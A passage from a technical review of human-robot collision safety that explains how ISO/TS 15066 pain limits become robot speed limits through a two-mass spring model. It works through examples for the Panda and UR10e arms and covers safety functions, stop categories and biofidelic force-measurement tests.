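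The figures also assume that the contact ends quickly. The Magdeburg pendulum bounced back after each blow, whereas a robot may keep pushing. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the most severe injuries occur when a body part is trapped and can be crushed.

### Crash tests, fractures and accident records

Before ISO published its pain limits, robotics researchers often borrowed injury measures from car-crash research, which already had plenty of data. A crash-test dummy carries sensors that record the forces on its body and the acceleration of its head, and researchers convert these readings into a risk of serious injury. Such tests can help rule out the worst outcomes of a blunt blow to the head or chest. Park, Haddadin and colleagues (2011), in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing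 the Stress Characteristics*, note that safety evaluations of robots had relied mainly on impact force and head acceleration. In their view, these criteria indicate severe injury but leave out bruises and cuts. Head acceleration also doesn't measure injuries to other parts of the body, such as a broken finger.

Other criteria measure the energy needed to break bone or tear tissue. For the skull, researchers load a sample until it fails and record the stress (force per unit area) against the strain (relative deformation). The area under that curve is the energy absorbed per unit volume up to fracture. For parts of the neck under tension, they approximate the energy to failure as

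E = ½ × F × d

where F is the peak force and d is the stretch at failure. The factor of one half assumes that force rises in proportion to stretch, as in a simple spring. For concussion, researchers have proposed a measure called Head Impact Power, which estimates the minimum power, or rate of energy transfer, that causes the injury.

Energy is attractive as a measure because it combines force and movement in one number. Zanella and colleagues also report that the energy needed to fracture a skull varied less with the rate of loading than peak force did. Fracture results vary less between individuals than pain thresholds do, because a break can be observed without anyone having to judge a sensation.

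The difficulty is that a fracture is far more severe than a bruise. The data come mainly from dead bodies, dummies and reconstructed accidents. A dead body doesn't swell or bruise as a living one does, and a dummy has no tissue to damage, so neither can supply the missing data on mild injury. An energy limit also has a weakness if it ignores the contact area. Zanella and colleagues illustrate this with pain, noting that a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results.

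Behrens and Elkmann looked for a way to express injury thresholds that does not depend on the impactor's shape. In their pilot, power density, meaning energy per unit of area and time, met that condition. The pilot tested only a few arms and hands, but if larger tests confirm the result, a single limit could cover both a padded robot arm and the corner of a gripper.

Accident records could test the margin under working conditions, but only if they showed whether the robot was running under power and force limiting (PFL), what limits the integrator had set, and how hard the robot hit. Someone writing an ordinary injury report has little reason to include these details. If the force of the impact is unknown, a broken finger could mean either that the limit was too high or that the robot exceeded it. An absence of reported injuries would also be weak evidence, since workers may not report bruises,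 and calculating an injury rate would require a count of harmless contacts. Records are better suited to exposing a serious failure, because one confirmed fracture at a force below the limit would refute the assumption that the limit lies below injury for that kind of contact.

### Pain or injury as the basis for limits

The limits could have been based on injury instead of pain. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots* describes an agreement among accident insurers, robot manufacturers and companies that use robots. They agreed that a person's mistake or a machine malfunction should cause, at worst, a harmless minor injury, such as a slight bruise or swelling under unbroken skin. DGUV describes two possible levels, the pain threshold and the onset of injury, with the choice depending on the collision risk in the application. According to Robotiq's *how safety levels are decided for cobots*, a blog post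 by a company that makes robot grippers, ISO's early drafts used the onset of injury before the committee changed to pain.

Critics object mainly that the pain limits slow robots down. In the collision model behind ISO's limits, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the permitted force, so a limit three times as high would let a robot move three times as fast. Behrens and colleagues expected limits based on pain to make robots slow, and called for a discussion about adding a slightly more severe level, such as the onset of injury, to future standards. Han and colleagues had the same concern when they proposed limits based on maximum bearable pain.

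The robot maker KUKA and the carmaker Daimler, which both stand to gain from faster robots, backed the injury-onset tests at Fraunhofer IFF as part of the search for an alternative to pain limits. DGUV and one of its member insurers commissioned the pain study. The companies' interest does not discredit the injury measurements, but it is a reason for a second laboratory to repeat them before anyone raises a limit.

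Another objection is that pain is a poor measure. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that mood and differences in the nervous system affect when a person reports pain. KAN (2014), a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, made the more basic objection that a standard should define its categories by the cause, the measured load on the body, rather than by an effect such as pain.

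In *Biomechanische Belastungsgrenzen*, a survey commissioned by KAN, Behrens, Lerez and colleagues (2014) worked with forensic doctors in Magdeburg to review research published since 1945. Of the 1,036 papers they assessed, only 37 were relevant to collaborative robots. They found no physical quantity that could provide useful limits for every kind of load and every part of the body.

The survey also led to a proposal to add two categories below the existing grades of injury in machinery standards. Category H, for "harmless", would cover contact that causes no pain. Category S0 would cover minor bruises and swellings that heal completely without treatment and leave the skin unbroken. A risk assessment could then distinguish between a harmless touch, a bruise, and an injury that needs a doctor.

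KAN placed the boundary between H and S0 at the onset of pain, and accepted that finding the corresponding loads would require research on pain. Its objection would therefore change how a standard states the limit more than the number. The scheme also puts a contact that hurts but leaves no mark in the same category as a bruise, although the Korean tests suggest that in slow contact pain can begin at loads far below those that bruise.

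The stronger argument for keeping the limits based on pain is practical. Researchers can measure the onset of pain on more than a hundred people, at almost every point on ISO's list, without injuring any of them. Injury-onset tests take weeks per subject and have so far covered only a few points on the arm and hand. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve blows to the face or neck that continue until a bruise appears. An injury-based limit for those areas would have to use a multiplier measured elsewhere on the body, and the 2023 results show that the margin between pain and injury is not dependable even on the arm and hand.

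## How a force limit becomes a speed limit

A robot exerts no force on a person until it touches them, so its controller can't check the force against a limit until contact begins, when it may be too late to act. In an example worked out below, the force on a struck hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after first contact. Integrators therefore need to know in advance how fast the arm may move. ISO/TS 15066 includes a simple collision model that converts a force limit into a speed limit.

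### Two masses and a spring

The model reduces the robot and the person to two blocks on a straight line, as Zanella and colleagues show in their reconstruction of the derivation. The robot is a block of effective mass m_R moving at speed v, and the body part is a block of effective mass m_H at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue. If the person is moving too, v is the robot's speed relative to the body part.

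When the robot meets the spring, it slows down and the body part speeds up. The spring is at its shortest when both blocks move at the same speed, v*. The model has no outside force acting on the blocks, so their total momentum stays the same:

m_R × v = (m_R + m_H) × v*

The robot began with a kinetic energy of ½ × m_R × v². At greatest compression, the two blocks together have ½ × (m_R + m_H) × v*², which is less. The spring holds the difference:

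ΔK = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the pair. It is smaller than either block's mass, and close to the lighter block's mass when the other block is much heavier.

A linear spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force F = k × x and stores an energy of ½ × k × x², which equals F² / (2k). Setting this equal to ΔK gives the peak force, F = v × √(μk). The permitted speed follows by putting in the force limit F_max:

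v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The permitted speed is proportional to the force limit and inversely proportional to the square root of the stiffness, k, and of the reduced mass. If k is 10% too low, the permitted speed is about 5% too high. A force limit that is 10% too high makes the speed 10% too high, so any error in the disputed pain limits causes the same percentage error in the speed.

### A Panda arm against a hand and a face

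Many robotics laboratories use the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm with seven joints. Zanella and colleagues use ISO's rule for effective mass to calculate 5.545 kg for the arm without a gripper or load. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists ISO's values for the human hand as an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a quasi-static force limit of 140 N. The limit for a blow is twice that, 280 N, which Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) use in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*.

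The reduced mass μ is 5.545 × 0.6 / 6.145, or about 0.541 kg. With k at 75,000 N/m, √(μk) is about 201.5, so each metre per second of speed produces about 201.5 N of peak force. The 280 N limit therefore allows the Panda to strike a free hand at up to 280 / 201.5, or about 1.39 m/s.

At that speed the arm carries about 5.4 joules of kinetic energy, but the tissue absorbs only 0.52 joules, roughly a tenth. The hand compresses by less than 4 mm and is already moving at 1.25 m/s when the force peaks. The model allows such a fast impact because the hand is light and free to move, so the arm pushes it away.

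A hand lying on a workbench cannot recoil when the robot hits it. Treating it as infinitely heavy makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's 5.545 kg, and √(μk) rises to about 645. With the quasi-static limit of 140 N, the permitted speed falls to about 0.22 m/s, less than a sixth of the speed for a free hand.

For the face, ISO gives an effective mass of 4.4 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 65 N, which is not raised for impacts. The reduced mass is then 2.45 kg, and the permitted speed is about 0.15 m/s. This is a relative speed, so a person who leans towards a stationary arm at 0.15 m/s is already at the limit.

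The table applies the same calculation to all 12 body regions, using ISO's force limits and the stiffnesses and effective masses listed by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi. The last three columns give permitted speeds for the bare Panda.

| Body region | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Free, transient limit (m/s) | Free, quasi-static limit (m/s) | Trapped, quasi-static limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
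| Skull and forehead | 150 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Face | 75 | 4.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Neck | 50 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Back and shoulders | 35 | 40 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Chest | 25 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Abdomen | 10 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Pelvis | 25 | 40 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 30 | 3 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 40 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
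| Hands and fingers | 75 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Thighs and knees | 50 | 75 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Lower legs | 60 | 75 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The formula allows a robot to hit the neck at 1.35 m/s, nine times the speed for the face, because ISO gives the neck a high force limit and a low effective mass. Replacing ISO's 300 N with the 70 N that the Magdeburg researchers proposed for the base of the neck would cut the allowed speed to 0.32 m/s.

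Zanella and colleagues publish speeds for the same arm, but three rows of their table do not match ISO's force limits. For a free hand and the 5.545 kg mass, their figures give about 1.99 m/s, which would require a quasi-static limit of 200 N instead of ISO's 140 N. Their chest speeds imply a limit of 154 N instead of 140 N, and their skull speeds 120 N instead of 130 N. The other nine rows match ISO's limits to within rounding. If an integrator used the published hand speed, the robot would, according to the model, strike with about 400 N, over 40% above the transient limit.

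### Pressure and contact area

On a small contact surface, the pressure limit applies first. It allows a force of p_max × A, where A is the contact area, so the formula becomes

v_max = (p_max × A) / √(μk)

When pressure is the limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. On the back of the hand, ISO allows 190 N/cm² in slow contact and 380 N/cm² in an impact. If the Panda holds a part with a flat, rounded-off end 5 mm square, an area of 0.25 cm², the permitted impact force is 95 N, and the permitted speed against a free hand drops from 1.39 to 0.47 m/s. An end with twice the area would allow 0.94 m/s. Against a trapped hand, the smaller end would allow only about 0.07 m/s.

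Zanella and colleagues go further, claiming that the tabulated force limits assume a nominal contact area of at most 1 cm², so an integrator who knows that the real area is 2 cm² may run the robot twice as fast. This is doubtful, because a contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. On the back of the hand, the two limits allow the same force at a contact area of about 0.74 cm². Above that, the force limit applies and a larger area allows no extra speed. The force and pressure limits come from different sources, so the area at which they match varies across ISO's body points, from about 0.5 cm² on parts of the hand to 1.3 cm² at the shoulder joint.

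The formula F = p × A uses an average pressure, but ISO's pressure limits derive from the highest reading under the plunger. A tool that lands at a slight angle concentrates the load on one edge, so the peak pressure can exceed the limit while the average is well below it. Integrators can be confident that the permissible force rises in proportion to contact area only if the surface meets the skin squarely.

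### Springy tissue, rebound and padding

ISO's model gives each body region a single stiffness, so force rises in proportion to compression. Real contacts tend to stiffen as they deepen. Svarny and colleagues mention a well-established alternative, the Hertz contact model, in which the force between two rounded elastic bodies rises with the 1.5 power of the compression. If a Hertz contact and a linear spring both reach 280 N at the same depth, the Hertz contact has absorbed only 80% as much energy, so the speed that produces 280 N is about 11% lower. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the pain limits, but it is in the unsafe direction because the linear model allows too high a speed.

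A single stiffness value per body region also does not account for the shape of the tool or for variation within the region. A narrow edge sinks into a palm more easily than a flat plate does, and the knuckles are harder than the flesh between the thumb and index finger.

Critics disagree about whether the model treats rebound too cautiously. ISO derives the formula from a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies stay together and the tissue absorbs all the energy they lose. Real collisions fall between sticking together and bouncing apart. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) therefore calls the assumption highly conservative.

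Zanella and colleagues reply that the formula does not need the assumption. The two bodies reach the same common speed at greatest compression whether they then stay together, as in a fully inelastic collision, or separate, as in an elastic one. The energy in the spring at that moment is ½ × μ × v² in both cases, so the peak force is also the same. This seems right, and it removes one reason to think the speed limit has a hidden safety margin.

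Padding on the robot gives a real gain because it absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the tissue. Svarny and colleagues add a term for a soft cover with stiffness k_s that can compress by a thickness d_s before it is flat:

½ × μ × v² = F² / (2k) + ½ × k_s × d_s²

A commercial air-filled pad, taken to have a stiffness of 3 N/mm and a thickness of 16 mm, absorbs 0.38 joules, while a trapped hand at the 140 N limit absorbs only 0.13 joules. Adding the pad doubles the permitted speed against a trapped hand from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s for the UR10e, a larger arm from Universal Robots. It would raise the Panda's limit from 0.22 to about 0.43 m/s.

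The extended formula assumes that the pad compresses fully, and it gives no prediction at speeds too low for that. It also applies only where the robot is padded. A pad on the robot's forearm absorbs nothing if the gripper strikes first.

### The effective mass of the robot

ISO lets integrators calculate the robot's effective mass with a fixed rule:

m_R = M / 2 + m_L

M is the total mass of the arm's moving parts, and m_L is the payload, which includes the gripper and the workpiece. The effective mass includes all of the payload but only half of M, because the parts of the arm near the base move less than the parts near the tool. If a Panda carried a gripper and workpiece with a combined mass of 2 kg, its effective mass would rise to 7.545 kg, and its speed limit for contact with a trapped hand would fall from 0.22 to 0.19 m/s.

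Even this simple rule needs data that integrators may not have. In *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues examined four commercial arms and found reliable manufacturer's figures for the joint masses of only one, the UR10e. They calculated its effective mass as 10.87 kg. Svarny and colleagues put the same robot's moving parts at about 30 kg, which makes the effective mass 15 kg. The two effective masses give speed limits of about 0.16 and 0.13 m/s, respectively, for contact with a trapped hand.

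The larger problem is that the mass felt in a collision depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. A door illustrates why. It swings easily if someone pushes on the handle, resists more if they push near the hinge, and does not move at all if they push on its edge towards the hinge. For a robot arm, the corresponding formula is

m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M(q)⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here q is the set of joint angles, and u is an arrow of length one in the direction of impact. The matrix M(q) describes how the arm's mass resists motion at each joint, and the matrix J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The expression in brackets is the acceleration that a force of one newton would give the contact point along u. Its inverse is the effective mass. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) uses this formula to explain why the force of a downward blow varied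 with the height of the tool and its distance from the base.

For the Panda in one tested set-up, Kirschner and colleagues calculated a pose-dependent mass of 2.9 kg, about half the 5.54 kg that the fixed rule gives. Using the lower mass raises the speed limit for a free hand only from 1.39 to 1.45 m/s, because the hand's 0.6 kg largely determines the reduced mass. The limit rises more when the body part is heavy or trapped, from 0.80 to 1.08 m/s for a blow to the chest and from 0.22 to 0.30 m/s for a trapped hand.

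Zanella and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the Panda's mass in 20 directions at points on a 5 cm grid throughout its workspace. Under the fixed rule, the permitted speed was 90% of the average pose-dependent speed for the hand and 57% for the chest. These percentages compare speeds at the same force limit, so the inconsistent force values in their table do not affect them.

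On this evidence the fixed rule is usually too strict, but in some poses it is too lenient. Zanella and colleagues cite an experimental study by Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2021), *Notion on the Correct Use of the Robot Effective Mass*, for both findings. The error is largest near a singular pose, such as an arm stretched out straight, where no joint movement can shift the tool further along the arm's length. Pushing on the tool in that direction is like pushing a door towards its hinge. As the arm nears such a pose, the bracketed expression approaches zero and the effective mass grows without limit, but the fixed rule still gives 5.545 kg. According to the 2022 paper, ISO/TS 15066 advises integrators to avoid contact near these poses.

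A more precise mass estimate does not necessarily give a safer speed. When the Panda struck a trapped hand simulator at speeds meant to produce 280 N, the speeds calculated from the pose-dependent mass produced 413 and 347 N in two positions. The fixed rule gave a lower speed, which produced 289 and 228 N. The fixed rule seems to have done better because it overestimated the mass, which partly made up for something missing from the model.

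The two-block model treats the robot as a coasting mass, but a real arm's motors may keep pushing after contact. Svarny and colleagues estimated the UR10e's mass from its collisions by adding up the force over time until its peak and dividing by the speed before impact. At low speeds this gave up to 60 kg, compared with 12.5 kg from the pose-dependent formula. The likely explanation is that the controller was still driving the arm forward, and Svarny and colleagues suggest including controller behaviour in the analysis alongside effective mass.

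Control software can also make an arm behave as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that multiplies the pose-dependent mass by a factor below one, so the arm yields more easily when pushed. In a simulation of a simple three-joint arm, halving this mass shortened a movement from 3.86 to 2.84 seconds while keeping within the formula's speed limit.

The result depends on whether the arm yields during a collision. The derivation requires error-free measurements of the contact force, and the force on a free hand peaks within about four milliseconds. If the controller takes longer than that to sense the contact and change the motor torques, the arm hits the person with its full mass. The gain is also small where the limits are tightest. Halving the Panda's 5.545 kg would raise its speed limit at the face from 0.15 to only 0.18 m/s.

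### The effective mass of the body part

ISO sets the effective masses of the forearm and leg higher than their anatomical masses. Zanella and colleagues give 1.4 kg as the anatomical mass of an average man's forearm, but ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but ISO uses 75 kg, the full body weight, for the whole leg because a standing person cannot pull a leg out of the way. These adjustments are cautious because a higher effective mass gives a lower speed limit.

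The 0.6 kg for the hand fits a hand that moves freely at the wrist. It may be too low for someone gripping a tool with a stiff wrist, because the forearm then has to move as well. Adding ISO's 2 kg for the lower arm brings the effective mass to 2.6 kg and cuts the Panda's permitted speed from 1.39 to about 0.77 m/s.

The robot's mass also has little effect on the speed limit when the hand is free to move. The KUKA Cybertech, a conventional industrial robot that Svarny and colleagues tested alongside two collaborative arms, weighs about 255 kg. Half of that, 127.5 kg, is 23 times the Panda's effective mass. Yet under the formula, the Cybertech can strike a free hand at 1.32 m/s, only 5% slower than the Panda. At that speed it would have about 110 joules of kinetic energy, of which the tissue is assumed to absorb half a joule.

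The calculation is correct as long as the hand keeps moving away. Zanella and colleagues warn that when the robot is much heavier than the body part, the leftover energy can cause a second movement or acceleration after the impact. If the robot pushes the hand back into a shelf, it traps the hand there at nearly full speed. The Cybertech's limit for a trapped hand is about 0.05 m/s.

### When the body part cannot recoil

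A trapped body part takes no share of the motion. In the model, m_H becomes infinite, the reduced mass becomes m_R, and all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue:

v_max = F_max / √(m_R × k)

Zanella and colleagues argue that ISO's treatment of quasi-static contact can understate this danger. As they read it, ISO lowers the force limit from the transient to the quasi-static value but keeps the body part's ordinary effective mass in the formula. For the Panda and a hand, this permits a speed of 140 / 201.5, or 0.69 m/s. If the hand is trapped, the model predicts a peak force of about 450 N at that speed, more than three times the 140 N limit.

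The excess depends only on the ratio of the two masses. The force on a trapped body part is greater than the limit by a factor of

√(1 + m_R / m_H)

The Panda would exceed the limit by a factor of 3.2 at the hand, 2.4 at the neck and 1.9 at the lower arm, but only 1.07 at the trunk, because the trunk's 40 kg is close to immovable for such a light robot. A UR10e with an effective mass of 15 kg would exceed the limit at the hand by a factor of 5.1. The mistake is therefore worst for heavy robots and for hands, the body part most likely to be between a gripper and a workbench.

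Kirschner and colleagues (2022) read ISO/TS 15066 differently. They treat the formula as a model of transient contact only, and find no model in the specification for a body part that cannot move. On their reading, an integrator would have to measure the force in that case. Researchers who calculate trapped contact often already use an infinite mass for the body part, as Svarny and colleagues do. The disagreement is about what ISO intended. On either reading, putting 0.6 kg into the formula for a hand on a workbench gives a speed that is far too high.

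The opposite error is to use the formula for a trapped body part everywhere. Zanella and colleagues point out that some researchers, including Benzi and colleagues, cap the robot's whole kinetic energy at the amount the tissue may absorb. For a free hand struck by the Panda, this would lower the energy cap from 5.4 joules to 0.52 and the speed limit from 1.39 m/s to 0.43. The lower limit is safe but slow, and it makes sense only where an integrator cannot rule out trapping.

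The force limit for a short blow against a trapped hand is also disputed. Many collaborative arms detect a collision and back away, freeing the hand well within half a second. Kirschner and colleagues show that ISO/TS 15066 defines transient contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil and in another by duration as well. A white paper from TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, treats any contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw. On that reading, the limit is 280 N and the Panda may strike a trapped hand at 0.43 m/s, whereas the stricter limit of 140 N allows only 0.22 m/s. The Mainz and Magdeburg studies offer little support for the looser reading at the hand, because neither tested a blow to a hand squeezed between a robot and a hard surface.

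Neither speed is enough to keep a trapped hand safe, because the formula accounts for the energy that the arm brings to the contact but not the force its motors apply afterwards. When Svarny and colleagues switched off every safety stop on one of their collaborative arms, a KUKA iiwa, the force on a trapped hand simulator exceeded 500 N even at low speeds. A speed limit for trapped contact therefore works only with a safety function that detects the contact and stops the arm from pushing.

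## How a robot is held to the limits and tested

Suppose a planner commands a UR10e to move its tool at 1.5 m/s towards a workbench where someone is resting a hand. The robot's controller calculates how each joint must turn and drives the motors. Meanwhile, a safety system compares the arm's measured motion with limits the integrator set beforehand.

The UR10e has four presets for these limits. Svarny and colleagues used two of them in their collision tests:

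| Monitored quantity | Second-strictest preset | Least strict preset |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 0.75 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Tool force | 120 N | 250 N |
| Power | 200 W | 1,000 W |
| Momentum | 10 kg·m/s | 100 kg·m/s |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| Stopping distance | 0.3 m | 2 m |

If the arm is ordered to move at 1.5 m/s under the stricter preset, it accelerates until it breaks a limit, at a tool speed of 0.75 m/s or slightly less, and the safety system cuts the power. Braking steadily from 0.75 m/s in the permitted 0.3 seconds takes about 11 cm, so the arm stops before reaching a hand that is further away than that when braking starts, and hits a nearer one at a reduced speed. Under the least strict preset, 1.5 m/s is well within the speed limit, so the arm carries out the order in full.

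Both presets allow the arm to move at 0.3 m/s, so nothing stops it before it touches the hand. In the collision model from the previous section, if the hand is trapped and the arm's effective mass is 15 kg, the force passes 120 N about 5 milliseconds after first contact. Roughly 10 milliseconds later it passes 280 N, ISO's limit for a blow to a free hand. It peaks at about 318 N after 22 milliseconds, even if the motors add no push. To keep the force below 280 N, the controller has to sense the contact and slow the arm within those 10 milliseconds.

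### Measured speed and inferred force

A safety function can limit speed directly. Sensors measure how fast each joint turns, and the function calculates the tool's speed from these measurements and the arm's geometry. The result is accurate only if the tool dimensions in the settings are correct. If the gripper holds a long rod whose length the integrator never entered, the end of the rod can move faster than the limit when the wrist turns.

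The force on a person's skin is harder to limit because the robot usually has no sensor there. The KUKA iiwa has a torque sensor in each joint. Its controller subtracts the torque needed to carry and move the arm, and treats the rest as an outside push. Svarny and colleagues set the limit for this external torque at 10 newton-metres. A push of 20 N reaches that limit if it acts half a metre from the joint's axis, but at 10 cm it takes 100 N. A push aimed straight at the axis produces no torque at that joint, although other joints may detect it. The force that triggers a stop therefore depends on the arm's pose and on the location and direction of the contact. If the payload weight in the settings is wrong, the controller also misestimates the external torque.

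Even with an accurate force estimate, the robot reacts too late to cap the force. The stricter UR10e preset cuts the tool-force limit from 250 to 120 N and tightens every other limit, but in tests on a trapped hand simulator it lowered the peak force by only 7% on average. The iiwa could still reach nearly 400 N even when its torque limit triggered an immediate power cut. The force setting is therefore the level at which the robot starts to react, and the force on a person may be much higher.

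The power limit restricts force multiplied by speed. A limit of 200 W allows about 267 N at 0.75 m/s but 1,000 N at 0.2 m/s, so it does little to restrain a slow, strong squeeze. The momentum limit restricts mass multiplied by speed. If the controller uses an effective mass of 15 kg, a limit of 10 kg·m/s allows 0.67 m/s, and a further 5 kg of payload lowers this to 0.5 m/s. A heavily loaded arm therefore moves more slowly, provided that the controller has the correct load.

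### How the arm stops

The type of stop also affects the force on a person. In a Category 0 stop, the safety system cuts the power at once and every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In a Category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to rest before the power goes off, and some robots can keep the arm on its planned path as it stops. In a Category 2 stop, the motors also bring the arm to rest but stay powered, and the safety system checks that the arm remains still.

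Svarny and colleagues found that two types of stop on the same robot reduced peak force by very different amounts. They fitted a UR10e with a touch-sensitive skin and connected it first to the arm's safeguard stop (Category 2) and then to its emergency stop (a path-keeping Category 1). Both stops began equally soon after contact. In tests with a trapped hand simulator, the safeguard stop lowered the peak force by an average of 10% compared with the arm without the skin, and the emergency stop lowered it by 56%.

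After an emergency stop, the UR10e's locked joints kept pressing on the simulator, whereas after a safeguard stop the robot generally bounced back and released it. The remaining force after the emergency stop stayed below the 140 N limit for lasting pressure. The iiwa also stayed in place after a collision, and its remaining force sometimes exceeded 140 N even with a soft pad. An integrator therefore has to check both the first peak and the force that follows it.

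### Reliability and robot classes

A speed limit doesn't protect people if the electronics that enforce it fail unnoticed. Machinery standards grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a to e, or by safety integrity level (SIL). A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when needed. Performance level d means, on average, less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, which is more than a century of continuous running. Level b allows up to one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A fleet of a thousand robots running day and night could meet level d and still have almost nine dangerous failures a year.

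The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 set one general requirement for all robots, level d or SIL 2. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s, and its safety functions need only level b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and needs level d or SIL 2. The UR10e weighs 33.5 kg and the iiwa 22.3 kg, so both are in Class II by weight alone.

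Class I robots can still cause pain on contact. Their 50 N maximum is below ISO's lowest force limit, 65 N for the face. But a robot pressing with 50 N through the flat end of a part 5 mm square exerts an average pressure of 200 N/cm², which exceeds ISO's limit of 190 N/cm² for the back of the hand.

The new edition also lists more safety functions. Hartmann and colleagues describe additions such as an interlock against unintended restarts, monitored standstill, and limits on stopping time and stopping distance. If a robot lacks the stopping limits, the manufacturer must measure its stopping time and distance at 33, 66 and 100% of its maximum speed, payload and reach. Software limits on where the arm may go replace what the old edition called "soft" axis limits. ISO also requires protection for the settings, including a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the settings that shows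 whether anyone has altered them. This protection is especially important when a planner sends the commands, because the planner must have no access to the settings.

Meeting these requirements does not make a limit correct. A level d function could hold a UR10e to 0.75 m/s for decades without a fault, even though the formula allows only 0.13 m/s for lasting contact with a trapped hand. A systematic review, *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, likewise states that reliable controls cannot guarantee safety unless someone also measures the force and pressure of contact.

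### The measuring instrument and the test

Section 6.3.3 of ISO 10218-2:2025 requires integrators to measure those forces and pressures, and Annex N offers a method. ISO/PAS 5672, written to support Annex N and ISO/TS 15066, gives a fuller procedure. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard, and its first edition, from November 2023, is still current.

The instrument imitates a part of the body. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, a review of safety tests for therapy robots, describes the usual design. A force sensor sits in a rigid housing behind a spring, and the spring carries a plate with a soft pad on top. A thin film over the pad records the pressure. The tester chooses the spring and pad to match the body area. For the back of the hand, Svarny and colleagues used a 75 N/mm spring and a pad of Shore hardness 70. Their instrument measured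 forces from 20 to 500 N with an error of up to 3 N, and took 1,000 readings a second.

The measured peak force depends slightly on the instrument. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) tested three instruments with a linear motor and a pendulum and found that their peak forces differed by 5% on average. At a limit of 280 N, this is 14 N, enough to turn a narrow pass into a fail. The uncertainty is still small compared with the disagreements about the pain limits.

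Under a final draft of ISO/PAS 5672, the tester prepares the robot in its real surroundings, makes it collide with the measuring instrument, analyses the force and pressure, and compares them with the limits for the relevant body area. The robot passes if no measured value exceeds its limit. If it fails, the integrator can modify the robot, for example by slowing it down, and must then repeat every step. The tester documents the conditions and results each time.

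For contact with a free body part, the tester can mount the instrument so that it moves when struck, or fix it in place and convert the readings. A heavier moving instrument lowers the allowed speed. Svarny and colleagues put theirs on drawer slides with a total moving mass of 5.3 kg, whereas ISO assumes 0.6 kg for a hand. For a 15 kg robot, the formula gives a speed limit of 0.52 m/s against the rig and 1.35 m/s against the hand, so a robot that passes on such a rig has a large margin for a hand that is free to move.

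The procedure covers how to measure a contact, but ISO leaves it to the risk assessment to identify which contacts to measure. Hartmann and colleagues note that choosing critical points depends on the integrator's experience, and they suggest using simulation to find places where the force is likely to be too high. If the integrator overlooks a gap between the elbow and a shelf, nobody measures the force there, and the application can still pass. ISO also leaves out friction, shearing and falls.

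### Collisions with and without a soft skin

Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions with three robots, the largest set of measurements among these studies. They wanted to separate the cushioning effect of a soft skin from its ability to trigger a stop. They used AIRSKIN, a commercial cover made of air-filled pads. A touch raises the pressure inside a pad, and the pad sends a stop signal. About 2 N at the point of impact was enough to trigger the signal. A punctured pad loses pressure and also stops the robot. Two of the seven researchers worked for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes AIRSKIN, but the team published its data for others to check.

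The table shows the average change in peak force compared with the same robot without a skin. A passive skin cushions the blow but sends no stop signal.

| Robot and its own reaction | Skin | Trapped hand | Free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, least strict preset | Passive | −6% | −40% |
| UR10e, least strict preset | Triggers Category 2 stop | −10% | −39% |
| UR10e, least strict preset | Triggers path-keeping Category 1 stop | −56% | Not tested |
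| iiwa, torque limit triggers Category 0 stop | Passive | −32% | −46% |
| iiwa, torque limit triggers Category 0 stop | Triggers Category 0 stop | −40% | −45% |
| iiwa, torque limit triggers Category 1 stop | Passive | −26% | Not tested |
| iiwa, torque limit triggers Category 1 stop | Triggers Category 0 stop | −67% | Not tested |

When the instrument could move, cushioning accounted for nearly all of the benefit. A stop signal did not change the peak, probably because the impact ended before the arm had slowed. The signal could still matter after the impact, because a robot with a passive skin may continue along its path and trap the person.

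When the hand was trapped, the stop mattered more, and the results varied with the settings. On the iiwa, some combinations of two stops even produced higher forces than either stop alone. Svarny and colleagues conclude that the iiwa's torque limit seems sufficient for safety without an active skin. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the peaks near 400 N that they measured without a pad, at least at the higher speeds.

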